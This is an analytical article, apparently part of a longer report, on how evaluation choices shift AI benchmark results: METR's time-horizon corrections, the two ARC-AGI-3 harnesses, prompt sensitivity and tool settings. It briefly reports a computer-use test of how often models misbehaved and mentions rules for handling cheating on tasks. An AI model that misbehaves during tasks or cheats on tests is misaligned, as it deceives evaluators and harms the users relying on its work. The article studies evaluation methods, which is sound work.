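P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50%, but only a little over one hour at 80%.

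In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. Its software had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty, without changing any of the models' answers, cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

METR then tried other reasonable methods, mainly on Opus 4.6, whose results were closest to the limit of the test. In one surprising result, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine when METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and removing them made it steeper, which lowered the horizon even though the results were strictly better.

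The horizon also fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. METR suspects that this is because a few tasks have a large influence on the result. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR reported in January 2026 that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest used estimates. METR's rough attempt to correct for errors in all the task lengths lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. METR has no model to sell, and most of its alternative analyses lowered its recent estimates. A developer that ran the same analyses privately could choose the curve that most favored its model.

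### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules the model has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. Astra has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ mainly because ARC Prize got the second with a harness that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on at each move.

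| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness lets a model save notes from one move to the next but discards its private reasoning after every move. The other harness keeps that reasoning and summarises long conversations. Astra scored higher with the other harness at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

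ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI had argued for the other harness five weeks before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models learn to keep their reasoning between moves, and its products run them that way. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move, and it lost its record of the earliest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

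OpenAI looked for a fault in the harness because its model had scored badly, much like a developer that inspects only the programming tests its model failed. Its argument could still be right. A customer who uses the model with these settings will learn more from the second harness, but someone who wants to compare companies' models needs results under matching conditions, which OpenAI's launch table didn't provide.

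The table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Those two scores came from the standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one, as a footnote disclosed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the mismatched figures. Astra's lead is still very large, but the table exaggerated it, since GPT-5.6 Sol had also improved considerably with the new settings.

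A tailored harness might have helped Anthropic's model too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and anyone can play 25 of the games and adapt a harness to them. If the result holds on games the harness's builders had not seen, the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table would come mostly from the software around the models.

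### Prompts, tools and other settings

The layout of a question can change a score. El Filali and Bedar warn that models trained with a particular chat format may fail badly when given plain text, and that spacing alone can cause large shifts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing separators, spacing and capitalisation, without changing the meaning of the questions, moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. Current models may be less sensitive. But the study also found that formats that helped one model often did not help another, so giving every model the same format does not treat them equally.

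Developers can also give a model extra instructions. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the message resembles one in its own coding product and wasn't optimised for the test. In its footnote, OpenAI mentions the message only for Astra and doesn't report how much it helped. Even with the message, Astra scored 64.5%, slightly below Claude Fable 5's 64.9%.

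An agent's score also depends on the tools it is given. On OSWorld 2.0, letting Opus 4.7 take several actions at once instead of one at a time raised its full completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score barely moved. GPT-5.5 always groups its actions. With single actions only, Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 would have been about one point instead of five.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a larger change to the same benchmark. It lets an agent type commands as well as use the screen, whereas the official tests mostly relied on the screen. It also uses one model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge for the points that code can't check. The official tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last two roles. Model judging accounts for only about 12% of the total score, but part of a score difference between two harnesses can still come from using different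 judges.

### Reporting more than one number

The most direct remedy is to publish the result for every reasonable choice. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels each score with its harness, and ARC Prize has promised to report both scores from now on. But it had already published both of Astra's scores on launch day, and the mismatched comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol still spread.

Evaluators could make such comparisons harder to misuse by reporting the difference between two models under every combination of choices. Two metrics, three rules for handling cheating and two harnesses give 12 combinations. If model A leads in 11 of them, readers can be fairly confident that these choices didn't decide the result, but if it leads in only six, the choices probably did. A developer could still add several versions of a choice that helps its model, so an outsider or the competitor should help to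 write the list of choices.

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the evaluator changes an assumption. It needs to cover combinations of changes as well as single ones. In METR's study, leaving out the public tasks and correcting for uncertain task lengths each lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by somewhat more than a third, and together they lowered it from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. A sensitivity analysis can only test assumptions that someone has thought of. METR also believes that the selection of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling choices.

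Both remedies depend on good records. Dong and colleagues recommend version numbers for the tasks, the environment and the scoring software, so that readers can trace a changed score to its cause. TNW quotes Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who similarly suggests that developers say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Settling the metric and the success rule in advance would also prevent developers from switching them after seeing the result.

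### A common harness or equal tuning

A third party can stop developers from adapting the harness to their own models by fixing one for everyone. But that harness may suit some models better than others. Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harness built around A | 70% | 55% |
| Harness built around B | 58% | 68% |

A leads by 15 points with the first harness, and B leads by 10 with the second. If each model uses the harness built around it, A leads by only two. An outside evaluator that developed its harness while testing A, perhaps because A was the best model available at the time, would favour A even with no stake in the result. A deliberately plain design doesn't avoid the problem, as the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 disadvantages models that rely on keeping their private reasoning.

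In a different test, which compared how often models misbehaved while using a computer, OpenAI itself ran every model in the same generic harness "for a fair comparison" and left out the extra protections in its own products. Astra had the lowest rate of misbehaviour, 2.4%, and adding the protections reduced it to 1.8%. OpenAI gave figures with protections only for its own models, though a customer might also want to know how Claude performs with Anthropic's protections.

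The alternative is to give every model the same tuning effort, such as 40 hours of engineering on practice tasks that don't appear in the test. Equal hours can still favor a model the engineers already know well. Each company could instead tune its own model within the same limits on time and computing cost, and an outsider could then run all the models on hidden tasks. This would remove the handicap of an unfamiliar harness, but the score would partly measure how good each company's engineers are at building a harness. That score is more useful to a buyer who will use the company's own software than to a researcher who wants to compare the models.
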